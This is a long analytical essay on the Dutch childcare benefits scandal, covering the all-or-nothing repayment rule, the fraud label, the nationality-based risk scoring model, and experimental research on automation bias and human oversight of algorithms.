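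In a lecture in April 2019, Michiel Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, gave an example based on a real case, with slightly simplified figures. A year of childcare costs €11,300. The parent gets €10,000 in benefit and has to contribute the other €1,300. All of the benefit goes to the childcare centre, but at a later inspection the parent can account for only €1,000 of the contribution. The missing €300 is less than 3 per cent of the costs.

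| Way of dealing with the missing €300 | Parent repays |
|---|---|
| Reclaim the unproven contribution | €300 |
| Reduce the benefit in proportion to proven costs: €10,000 × 11,000 ÷ 11,300 = €9,735 | €265 |
| All or nothing | €10,000 |

The parent has to repay 33 times the shortfall, although the child went to the centre and the centre received the money. Parents on the lowest incomes got the largest benefits, so they also faced the largest debts. The department ignored only rounding differences, and it interpreted these narrowly. In one case a parent had costs of €11,891 for 2013 and could show payments of €11,775.56. The department set the year's benefit at zero because of the remaining €115.44. Even the court found this too strict. It overruled the department in April 2019 and abandoned the rule altogether six months later.

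When the judges asked the department why it needed such a harsh rule, it answered mainly that the rule deterred cheating. It argued that if officials merely corrected overstated claims, parents could exaggerate their costs and risk losing only the excess if someone checked. That is a fair objection to correction without any penalty, but the government had already raised the fines for benefit fraud to as much as 100 per cent of the amount involved, and officials can reserve fines for people who cheat. The all-or-nothing rule treated a parent who had lost a receipt the same as one who had invented the expense. The repayment also depended on how much benefit the parent received, regardless of how much was unproven.

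Some large debts were unrelated to this rule. The department paid the benefit in advance based on parents' own estimates, and a parent who misjudged the hours of childcare by half an hour a day could owe €1,200 by the end of the year. About 15 per cent of parents who had met every condition still faced a high repayment. These routine debts made the debts caused by the rule harder to notice. Asscher knew early on that parents were repaying large sums, but he thought most of the demands were correct and of this kind.

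### The "intent or gross negligence" label

People who could not pay a benefit debt could normally ask for a personal repayment plan. They paid what they could afford each month for two years. The tax authority then demanded no further instalments, though for another three years it could deduct what was still owed from their benefits and tax refunds. People labelled *opzet/grove schuld*, meaning intent or gross negligence (the official English translation uses "malice"), could not get such a plan. For Scheltema's figure of €10,000, the standard 24 instalments come to €417 a month, for someone whose income had been low enough to qualify for a large benefit. The tax authority could generally pursue the debt without a time limit. Debt counsellors could turn these parents away, and other organisations also regarded them as fraudsters.

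The tax authority used the size of a debt to decide which cases to examine for intent, although intent depends on what the individual knew and wanted. At first it considered the label for debts above €1,500, and from mid-2016, for efficiency, for debts above €10,000 per year and type of benefit. A February 2016 memo proposed that officials apply the label by default, without any check, to every parent who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, so that 7,000 requests for repayment plans could be cleared quickly.

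The House of Representatives received this memo the day after the final hearing in 2020, and that year's inquiry could not establish whether anyone had carried out the proposal. The government also told parliament of indications that the tax authority had, for a time, labelled everyone above €3,000, but these came from a memo of unclear status, so they are weak evidence that anyone carried out the proposal.

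If officials did apply it, the two rules made each other's effects worse. Scheltema's parent was €300 short, which the all-or-nothing rule turned into a debt of €10,000. A debt of that size would then have counted as proof of intent or gross negligence, even though the department's own rule had produced almost all of it.

Ordinary practice was not much more careful. About two-thirds of requests for a personal plan failed because of the label, and in many cases no second official looked at the decision. Parents were often labelled because they had been late in reporting that the childcare had stopped. Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people. When the government later checked a random sample, it found that 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by the criteria of 2020. That figure includes cases in which officials had not properly recorded their reasons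 or had not told the parent what they were, so some of these parents may have acted with intent or gross negligence. But the sample shows that the authority had seldom both established this and explained its finding to the parent.

### How officials, ministers, MPs and judges relied on one another

A parent's case could go from the official who checked the papers to another who dealt with the objection, and then to judges. Ministers discussed the rule, and MPs asked questions about it. Both inquiries tried to explain why none of these people stopped it for so long.

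The strict reading of the law persisted partly because the department and the courts each treated the matter as already decided by someone else. In a case that ended in June 2016, the department told the Council of State that the law left it no room to take account of costs a parent had proved. The judges agreed. The department then treated such rulings as confirmation that it had no choice, although it had itself chosen the strict reading in 2009. The 2020 inquiry found that administrators and the justice system "effectively reinforced each other".

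Ministers deferred to the court in the same way. In late 2012 Weekers asked his officials to reclaim only the contributions that parents had failed to pay, and on 17 December he approved a plan to do so. Two days later the Council of State upheld full recovery in a similar case. His officials then advised him to reclaim everything, and he felt unable to depart from the highest court's interpretation of the law. Asscher, too, told the inquiry that the court had found that the tax authority was right.

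Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, had the same doubt. In November 2014 he wrote in the margin of a memo that he wondered why parents had to repay the whole amount. His department proposed a change in the law to the Ministry of Social Affairs, and Wiebes agreed to telephone Asscher if the ministry refused. Its officials refused in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes, so he never made the call. Asscher testified that the proposal had never reached him.

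A year later, after MPs and journalists had made Wiebes uneasy about another childcare case, he called in the team handling it. He heard what he described to the inquiry as "an appalling stream of vitriol" about the parents, and left the meeting convinced that the parents were thoroughly malicious. He had asked questions, as a conscientious superior should, but he asked only people who already believed the accusation.

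Several senior officials testified that the all-or-nothing rule had troubled them deeply. Blokpoel called it "a major headache". The inquiry found very little sign of this concern in the documents they sent to ministers, and Wiebes said he had read one of the memos as a warning that the department was being too soft. Witnesses have an interest in remembering their own doubts, so the documents are probably more reliable. The documents contain some warnings, but these were usually about one particular childcare agency and did not make clear whether the parents had cheated or made a mistake.

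The 2020 inquiry concluded that Weekers, Wiebes, Asscher and Rutte had all helped to start the hard approach to fraud, but that the ministers had not seen the scale of the problem. It criticised legislators for passing a law without a hardship clause, which would have allowed exceptions in extreme cases. The Council of State's advisory department had recommended such a clause in 2004. The cabinet objected, essentially because it believed that the Benefits department handled so many payments that it had to operate like a machine, and that exceptions would interfere. The House of Representatives considered adding the clause but never voted on it.

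MPs sometimes took the parents' side. In 2010 the House passed a motion asking the government to recover money from a fraudulent agency and to spare parents who had acted in good faith. The ministers replied that parents were responsible for their own applications and could sue the agency, which had been bankrupt for six months. MPs later voted down a similar motion about another agency. The 2024 inquiry judged that MPs had passed poor laws and failed to repair them, and that MPs and journalists had together driven the push for a tougher fraud policy.

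Both inquiries severely criticized the judges. The first found that they had for years helped maintain a ruthless application of the law that went beyond what it required. The second found that the administrative courts had known about the devastating results and ignored them. It recommended moving the judicial division of the Council of State, which also advises the government on bills, into the ordinary judiciary.

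The second inquiry also warned that the underlying patterns persisted and that a similar scandal "could happen again tomorrow". In its response, the cabinet recalled that its predecessor had in 2021 called the affair a black page in the history of Dutch government. The government had promised to report annually on what it was doing with the inquiry's recommendations. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee reminded it of that promise, according to the finance ministry's note *Reactie verzoek VC SZW over voortgangsrapportage aanbevelingen PEFD* (2026).

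### Whether an algorithm caused the scandal

The order of events counts against the claim, common in popular accounts, that an algorithm wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The department chose the all-or-nothing rule in 2009 and was stopping the benefits of whole groups of parents in the scheme's early years, well before it stepped up its automated risk checks in 2013. The suspicion in CAF 11 began with municipal inspectors, and neither the order to stop payments nor the label of intent or gross negligence required a risk score.

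The 2020 report cannot be used to determine how much the risk classification model contributed, because risk profiles that used nationality were outside its remit. Its limited coverage of them is not evidence that they were harmless. The 2024 inquiry examined them and found that flaws in risk-based checks had made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion, violating their rights to privacy and equal treatment. It also found that organisations had made matters worse by passing on unsubstantiated risk scores. In February 2014 the anti-fraud managers added the CAF's files to the sources for risk selection, so investigators' suspicions about an agency could influence which parents the department later selected.

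If the department had not used the model but had changed nothing else, the CAF parents would still have lost their benefits. An official who picked files at random would also have found missing signatures and unproven payments, and would have had to set those benefits at zero. Random selection would have harmed different parents, perhaps fewer of them, and the burden might have fallen less heavily on people without Dutch nationality. If the department had instead kept the model and dropped the all-or-nothing rule, the parents the model selected would still have faced extra checks, delays and discrimination, which were wrong in themselves, but a parent who was €300 short would have had to repay only about €300.

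## What Dutch officials did with the cases the risk model selected

The Benefits department ran the risk classification model once a month from April 2013 to November 2019, just before it finalised the next rent and childcare benefit payments. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. This was the closest either welfare scheme came to having people routinely review what a machine had flagged, and the department has records of about 93,000 such cases.

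### How an application got its score

Staff built the model in 2013 from applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. A program compared the two groups on several dozen indicators, such as the type of childcare, the parent's income and any existing benefit debts. The finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), gives the distance between home and childcare as an example. If errors were more common beyond, say, 10 kilometres, the program set a cut-off there and raised the score of applications beyond it. Indicators that separated the two groups more clearly had more weight, and values typical of correct applications lowered the score. The total was a risk score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.

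Accounts differ on how many applications then went to officials. An employee told the Dutch data protection authority that officials received the 100 with the highest scores (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2020). The department said it checked in principle everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. The finance ministry says the number depended on how many staff were available. The ministry's account fits the totals better than the employee's, since about 26,000 childcare applications in 71 months is roughly 370 a month. If the ministry is right, the same application could reach an official in one month and go straight to payment in another.

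The department used the officials' decisions to retrain the model. An application that an official had corrected could become an example of an incorrect one. If officials wrongly cut the benefits of parents who had not answered a letter, retraining would therefore have made the model better at finding parents who do not answer letters. The department also had officials assess some randomly chosen applications, which would have weakened this effect. But if officials judged these applications by the same strict rules, they would have added the same mistakes to the examples.

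### Who ended up at the top of the list

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and applicants who were not got a higher score. The ministry says the indicator was included because of the Bulgarian fraud of 2013 and because, in the staff's experience, people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes in their applications. Foreigners are entitled to the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The data protection authority judged the use of nationality unlawful because the department could have used less intrusive information, and discriminatory because the distinction was disproportionate to its purpose. The junior finance minister endorsed these conclusions, according to a second ministry letter of December 2021.

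In a narrower defence against Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the model's effect on human rights, the government argued that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, even if the model does not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Amnesty's reply is convincing, and the data protection authority had already reached the same view. Some press reports, however, overstated the role of nationality. The model treated anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, so a second nationality did not raise the score.

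The department removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019, because it had lost most or all of its predictive value. The tax authority acknowledged that low income had also counted against applicants since at least March 2016, as NL Times reported in *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021).

A government analysis, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022), compared the people whose applications officials had handled with everyone receiving the benefit.

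| Childcare benefit, 2015–2019 | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Average annual income of applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Median time since citizen service number was activated | 2 years | 28 years |

The last row refers to another indicator, which the department used to estimate how long someone had been in the country. Removing citizenship from the model would therefore not have stopped it from singling out recent immigrants. The department acknowledges in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) that this indicator also had a discriminatory effect.

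The 2022 analysis attributes the pattern partly to the large benefits that people on low incomes receive. But the score was supposed to estimate the chance of an error, not the size of the benefit. The analysis could not measure how much any single indicator mattered, because the weights kept changing and the indicators affected one another. It found that most selected people differed from the average on many indicators at once, so changing one characteristic would probably not have kept them off the list.

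Officials could also discriminate without the model. Amnesty reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the department investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

### What officials knew about a flagged case

According to Amnesty, officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. The data protection authority had already established this, and the finance ministry confirms it, adding that officials did not know the score either.

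*Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), which the ministry commissioned from the consultancy PwC, drew on 56 interviews and more than 2,300 documents. It found that officials knew the selected applications had high scores but could not see the numbers or what lay behind them. Several employees indicated that officials asked for documents, as their instructions required, and possibly searched with extra care for the risk in order to confirm the score. These are recollections from years later, and the word "possibly" is PwC's. Such a reaction would be understandable, though, because an official who knows only that something is probably wrong has no clear point at which to stop looking, while one who knows that the only oddity is a childcare centre 12 kilometres away can ring the centre and settle the matter.

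In other respects these officials were better placed than Robodebt staff. The department matched the number of cases to the staff available. Officials first judged for themselves whether an application looked risky, and approved it without further investigation if it did not. Otherwise they could write to the applicant, consult other records or contact the childcare centre. They therefore had evidence besides the flag and could disagree with it. But once they found a mistake in a childcare application, the all-or-nothing rule left them much less freedom.

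New applicants whose cases were selected had to wait for their money, sometimes for several months, which could get them into financial difficulty. People who already received the benefit and had asked for a change continued to receive the old amount while officials examined the request. Amnesty therefore overstates the immediate effect of selection when it describes it as a suspension of payments.

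### What happened to the 93,000 applications

PwC gives the following totals for 2014 to 2019.

| | Childcare benefit | Rent benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 26,054 | 66,828 | 92,882 |
| Investigated | 20,650 | 55,572 | 76,222 |
| Benefit corrected downwards | 16,336 | 45,255 | 61,591 |
| Benefit corrected upwards | 1,814 | 4,115 | 5,929 |

Officials corrected 66 per cent of the selected applications downwards and 6 per cent upwards, and left the rest unchanged. About 16,700 applications, or 18 per cent, led to neither a letter nor a correction. PwC could not tell how many of these applications officials had approved at first sight and how many they had approved after checking them against other records.

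According to the department's 2024 study, the almost 93,000 applications led to 3,700 objections and 334 appeals. Even if all the objections came from people whose benefit had gone down, only about 6 per cent of that group objected. This low rate is weak evidence that the unchallenged decisions were right, because people also fail to object when they do not understand a decision or have lost their papers.

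The compensation scheme for the childcare benefits scandal is for parents who received childcare benefit, but most of the more than 80,000 people the model selected had applied for rent benefit. It is therefore misleading that only about 5,500 of them, roughly 7 per cent, have been recognised as victims. The 2024 study sampled childcare applications the model had selected. Apart from a group chosen because they were victims, the sample included 500 applicants, of whom 146 (29 per cent) had been recognised as victims. The share was between 26 and 35 per cent whether the official had stopped, cut, kept or raised the benefit. It was 32 per cent where the official had raised it, so for many of these parents the harm probably came from some other decision.

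The 5,500 are also a small part of the roughly 44,000 people who have received compensation, so most victims were probably never selected by the model. The two counts date from different years, however, and the larger one is disputed.

Officials applied the label of intent or gross negligence to parents in 3,085 of the childcare cases the model had selected, about 12 per cent. They did so in 612 of the selected rent benefit cases, less than 1 per cent. Neither study could establish whether the debts in these cases came from the check that followed the model's selection.

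### How the scores spread to other uses

The department had built the scores to decide which applications to examine before payment. PwC found that it also used them to look for organised fraud. A screening team summarised fraud tips, and 41 of the 79 summaries PwC obtained included risk scores, for more than 9,000 people in all. In three of these cases, the department opened an investigation partly because of the scores. The scores were also given as a reason for another investigation, of 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit.

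In two further cases the department used the score to choose whom to investigate from a group of 2,220 people. A high score was one of six criteria, and anyone who met two could be investigated. Another was an entry in the tax authority's register of fraud signals, the FSV. Since a check prompted by a high score could lead to an entry in the register, a person could in principle meet both criteria because of one high score.

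The department also joined other government bodies in inspecting addresses. It selected 107 addresses at least partly because of risk scores, and for 56 of them the score was the only reason. The inspections led to a change of benefit at 11 of the 107. PwC concluded that these wider uses had helped determine whom the authorities looked at but had not directly caused corrections. That is true only in the sense that someone always investigated first, and these people might not have been investigated without the score.

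PwC could not establish how widely the scores had been shared. Colleagues within the department who asked for scores usually got them, and nobody kept a record. The department refused requests from outside. PwC searched 46 shared mailboxes but no individual ones.

The department stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It continued to use the last set of scores to select addresses until mid-July 2020, when its management ended the model's use for good. The stated reason was that the model did not comply with European data protection law, since nobody had adequately described the risks to privacy or the measures against them.

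### The 2024 comparison of case files

The department then tried to find out whether officials had been harder on the people the model selected. It drew 1,200 files from the model's selections and 1,200 from other checks, each split evenly between the two benefits. Each of the four resulting sets of 600 had six groups of 100 files. There was one group each for cases where the official had stopped the benefit, cut it by at least the average amount, cut it by less, left it unchanged or raised it, and a sixth for recognised victims.

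The comparison files for childcare came from a check on people who received large benefits, which the department regarded as high risk. The files for rent were those of people whom an official had earlier marked for manual checking. Department employees who had never worked on the model's cases went through the files and recorded each step without judging it. The researchers had decided beforehand what counted in the applicant's favour, such as a telephone call, and what counted against the applicant, such as a missing reminder. Professors Rick van Baaren, a psychologist, and Peter van der Heijden, a statistician, supervised the work.

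| Childcare benefit files | Selected by the model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Official asked for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Reply missing or incomplete | 221 of 448 (49%) | 197 of 499 (39%) |
| Official then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |
| Applicant objected or asked for a review | 67 of 600 (11%) | 81 of 600 (14%) |
| Department granted the objection or review | 46 of 67 (69%) | 51 of 81 (63%) |
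| Official tagged the applicant for continued manual checking | 233 of 600 (39%) | 186 of 600 (31%) |

The department found no indication that officials had treated the flagged applicants more harshly. Officials had sent them more reminders and telephoned them more often. The study reports telephone contact in 140 of the model's files and 83 of the others, but its figures for the separate groups add up to only 74 and 44. Few applicants in either set ended up in the fraud register within a year (28 of the model's against 34 of the others, of 1,200). The main disadvantage for flagged applicants was the tag, which sent every later change or application to an official but seldom led to a new request for documents.

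The pattern of reminders was different in the childcare files in which the official stopped the benefit, where reminders mattered most. In the model's group, 88 of the 92 applicants who had received a letter did not reply in full. Officials sent a reminder to 6 of those 88 (7 per cent), compared with 6 of 53 (11 per cent) in the comparison group. They also gave the tag to 91 of the 100 people in the model's group and 51 of the 100 in the comparison group, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

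These figures do not prove that the flag made officials harsher either. A reminder can prompt a parent to send the missing papers and so keep the benefit from being stopped. Files in which the benefit was stopped are therefore less likely to include a reminder.

The study could not compare how often officials stopped or cut a benefit, the most obvious measure of harshness, because it had fixed the number of files with each outcome in advance. For the same reason, its percentages do not represent the whole population. Officials raised the benefit in 7 per cent of the childcare applications the model selected, but such cases made up a sixth of the sample.

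The comparison files had also been flagged, but in another way, so the study can at best show that officials treated the two groups much alike. It contains no ordinary applications, so it cannot show whether a flag as such made officials stricter. The rent comparison cannot show even that the two groups were treated alike. Applicants in its comparison group had usually gone through a check shortly before, so officials asked for documents in only 12 of 600 cases, and the department itself judged the group unsuitable.

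Nobody reassessed whether the decisions were correct or proportionate. The department said this was because the law and the available information might have changed since they were made. The researchers found no references to nationality in the files and concluded that it had played no part in how the cases were handled. But the data protection authority had established that officials looked at applicants' nationality in the computer system when they assessed selected cases, so the lack of written references does not show that nationality had no influence.

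Van Baaren and Van der Heijden supported the report but warned that officials might have been needlessly hard on every group. They recommended research into the causes, including the proportion of correct and incorrect applications officials receive. An official who sees almost only suspect files may come to expect mistakes in all of them.

### Why the correction rate cannot settle the matter, and a test that could

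Officials corrected two-thirds of the flagged applications downwards. PwC treated this as a success for the model, writing that the department had been able to prevent repayments for more than 60,000 people, but it was a success only if the corrections were right.

A good model and a poor one can produce the same correction rate. Suppose that a share *e* of the flagged applications really claimed too much and officials found all of these, but also lowered a share *f* of the sound applications, for example because a document was missing. The correction rate is then *e* + (1 − *e*) × *f*. This is 66 per cent if *e* is 60 per cent and *f* is 15 per cent, and also if *e* is 20 per cent and *f* is 57.5 per cent. In the first case the model is good and officials make a moderate number of mistakes. In the second, most of the people who lose money have done nothing wrong.

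The second case could happen because officials search until they find something to justify the flag, or because the rules penalise trivial faults. The value of *f* is unknown, but it was not zero, since the finance ministry admits that officials wrongly corrected benefits when applicants did not send documents or when the department failed to record them properly.

To tell these explanations apart, the department could have given one group of officials a mixture of flagged and randomly chosen applications without revealing which were which. A second group would have handled some of the flagged applications as usual, knowing they had high scores. The invented figures below show what each explanation would predict on its own.

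| Share of applications corrected downwards | Flagged, official knows | Flagged, official does not know | Random, official does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds faulty applications | 66% | 66% | 10% |
| Officials defer to the flag | 66% | 15% | 10% |
| The rules catch almost anyone | 66% | 66% | 60% |

The difference between the first two columns measures the effect of knowing about the flag, and the difference between the last two measures how well the model selects. With 400 applications in each column, a difference of about seven percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance.

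Hiding the score would not be enough, since officials who receive only high-scoring applications know that each one scored high. They would have to receive a mixture of high- and low-scoring applications. Even then, they might recognise the typical flagged applicant, a single parent on a low income.

As a second step, other assessors, with more time and direct access to the childcare centres, would have to establish what each family was entitled to. The department trained the model on its officials' past corrections, so the model could be very good at finding people who struggle with paperwork, which would produce the same figures as the first row. The officials' decisions in the experiment could be kept from affecting payments so that nobody lost money, but asking randomly chosen parents for documents would still burden them.

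In 2015 the department began a plan called the Green Lane, checking random samples of low-scoring applications to see whether it could safely approve them all without investigation. It had to be 95 per cent certain that no more than 1 to 1.5 per cent of applications contained errors. It gave up in 2016 because the samples were too much work. The results would not have allowed a fair comparison with high-scoring applications anyway, because officials usually asked those applicants for documents but did not ask applicants in the Green Lane for any.

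The government's 2022 analysis recommended random samples and control groups for future models. It is too late to run the full test on the old model because the department cannot reconstruct how it made its selections. In late 2024 the department was piloting a new model for rent benefit, which could still be tested this way.

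## Experiments on whether people defer to machine recommendations

The Dutch department never tested whether a flag by itself changed its officials' decisions. Psychologists and political scientists have run simplified versions of that test since the 1990s, mostly on volunteers who judge invented cases on a screen. The researchers know the right answer to each case and randomly assign the advice each volunteer gets. This lets them measure how the same people would have decided without the machine, which is very hard to work out from old case files.

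### How an experiment tells deference from sound trust

People should usually follow a machine that is usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, therefore calls reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

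In a common design, participants give a first answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. Researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong. If only two answers are possible, there are four combinations of first answer and advice.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was right | No conflict, nothing to learn | Switching is over-reliance |
| First answer was wrong | Keeping the answer is under-reliance | No conflict, nothing to learn |

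Other experiments give two groups identical advice but tell one group that it comes from a machine and the other that it comes from a human expert. Comparing the groups shows whether people give advice extra weight because it comes from a machine, but not whether they give it too much weight, since both groups may accept bad advice at the same rate. An official who would defer just as readily to a colleague can still wrongly stop a parent's benefit by following a machine's advice.

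Both kinds of error have killed people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

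### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used a few features of an aircraft's shape to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look.

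In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, randomly chosen to be right or wrong, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, who was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. In the remaining rounds, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

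Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The researchers mainly wanted to know how this depended on participants' background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people who know a little about AI to overrate their understanding of it and rely on it most. The estimates fit that expectation. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

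Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as aversion at the bottom of the scale, automation bias in the middle and well-judged use at the top. But the curve counts every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so the peak could also mean that people in the middle made more use of good advice. Another result is better evidence that experience helps. Among participants who had done badly when practising the task, about half of the switches after AI advice were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot. However, few participants were near the top of the scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1.

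Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who had got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect practice score. Participants switched more in the harder rounds. They followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested algorithm, but when the adviser was still being tested, they followed the algorithm more often.

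### West Point cadets and the general public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. The director of a compulsory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets, offering a tiny bonus towards their course marks for taking part, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

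The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check all the features and so could have seen that the advice was wrong.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
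| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

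The cadets were harder to sway than the comparison group, and neither group treated AI advice significantly differently from human advice. The cadets did respond to how well tested the adviser was. In a breakdown by type of advice, they switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (These rates are about half as high as the overall rates in the paper's summary tables, so the differences between them are more reliable than the rates themselves.) Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible in real life, but in this experiment the researchers randomised the description separately from whether the advice was right, so relying on the description could not help the cadets spot mistakes.

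The last row of the table is the paper's measure of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. The paper concludes that cadets and the public were equally averse, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The paper's figures do not support this. About half of the advice was right, so cadets received correct AI advice in roughly 258 of the easier rounds, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answer would have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of these rounds, although they had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The count almost certainly includes many rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

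It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets scored much higher on the AI index (0.41 against 0.25), yet a person's score did not predict whether they followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for other differences. That result is hard to reconcile with the curve in the nine-country study. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to training. The academy selects its cadets, the public sample came from nine countries, and the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

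### Officers who trusted the machine less

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting by testing a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses to select targets on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

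Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. More detailed information removed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

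The result is important because legal writing on military AI often assumes that officers will rubber-stamp whatever the software proposes. These participants did not trust a recommendation more because it came from a machine. But they could have trusted colleagues more and still approved too many strikes on both kinds of advice. Closing the gap is not obviously an improvement either. The extra detail may have helped participants recognise sound nominations, or it may only have made every nomination look more convincing and so removed a healthy suspicion.

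### Advice that fits a stereotype

In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for research on officials' biases towards algorithms together with the organisational problems algorithms can cause. Their three earlier experimental studies in the Netherlands examined the biases. In the first, participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform that contradicted other evidence about them. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, while others believed a human expert had. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the study found no automation bias in this sense.

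The second study confirmed that result and also tested for selective adherence, the researchers' term for following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it does not. The researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

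This is a different failure from automation bias, and adding a human check can make it worse. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 applicants from a minority and 100 from the majority, and officials dismiss 50 of the wrong flags against the majority but only 30 of those against the minority. After the human check, 70 innocent people from the minority remain under suspicion, compared with 50 from the majority. An audit of the model alone would miss this disparity because the model made the same number of mistakes about each group.

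The third study tested Dutch civil servants. They too showed no automation bias, but they showed no selective adherence either. The study took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the government, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but it is also possible that the officials recognised the purpose of a question about an ethnic minority and an algorithm, and answered as they knew they should. Neither the experiment nor the department's later comparison of its own case files can show which explanation is correct.

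### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments have made human oversight a legal condition for using algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined whether people can do what these rules require. He surveyed 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 manuals, policies and court rulings about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Each document took one of three approaches to human oversight.

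| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself | 20 | Any token human involvement gets round the rule |
| Insist that officials keep their discretion | 14 | People are bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm |
| Require "meaningful" oversight | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients do not reliably help |

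Unlike the first objection, which is about nominal sign-off, the second applies even where officials have real authority. Police officers in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores that favour release. They detain more people as a result, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

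The documents that demand meaningful oversight require officials to be free to disagree, to understand the algorithm and to weigh all the other evidence. Green finds little evidence that any of these is a remedy. The judges were free to disagree and still made things worse. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias in some respects but does not eliminate it.

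Green also argues that oversight rules make bad systems look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

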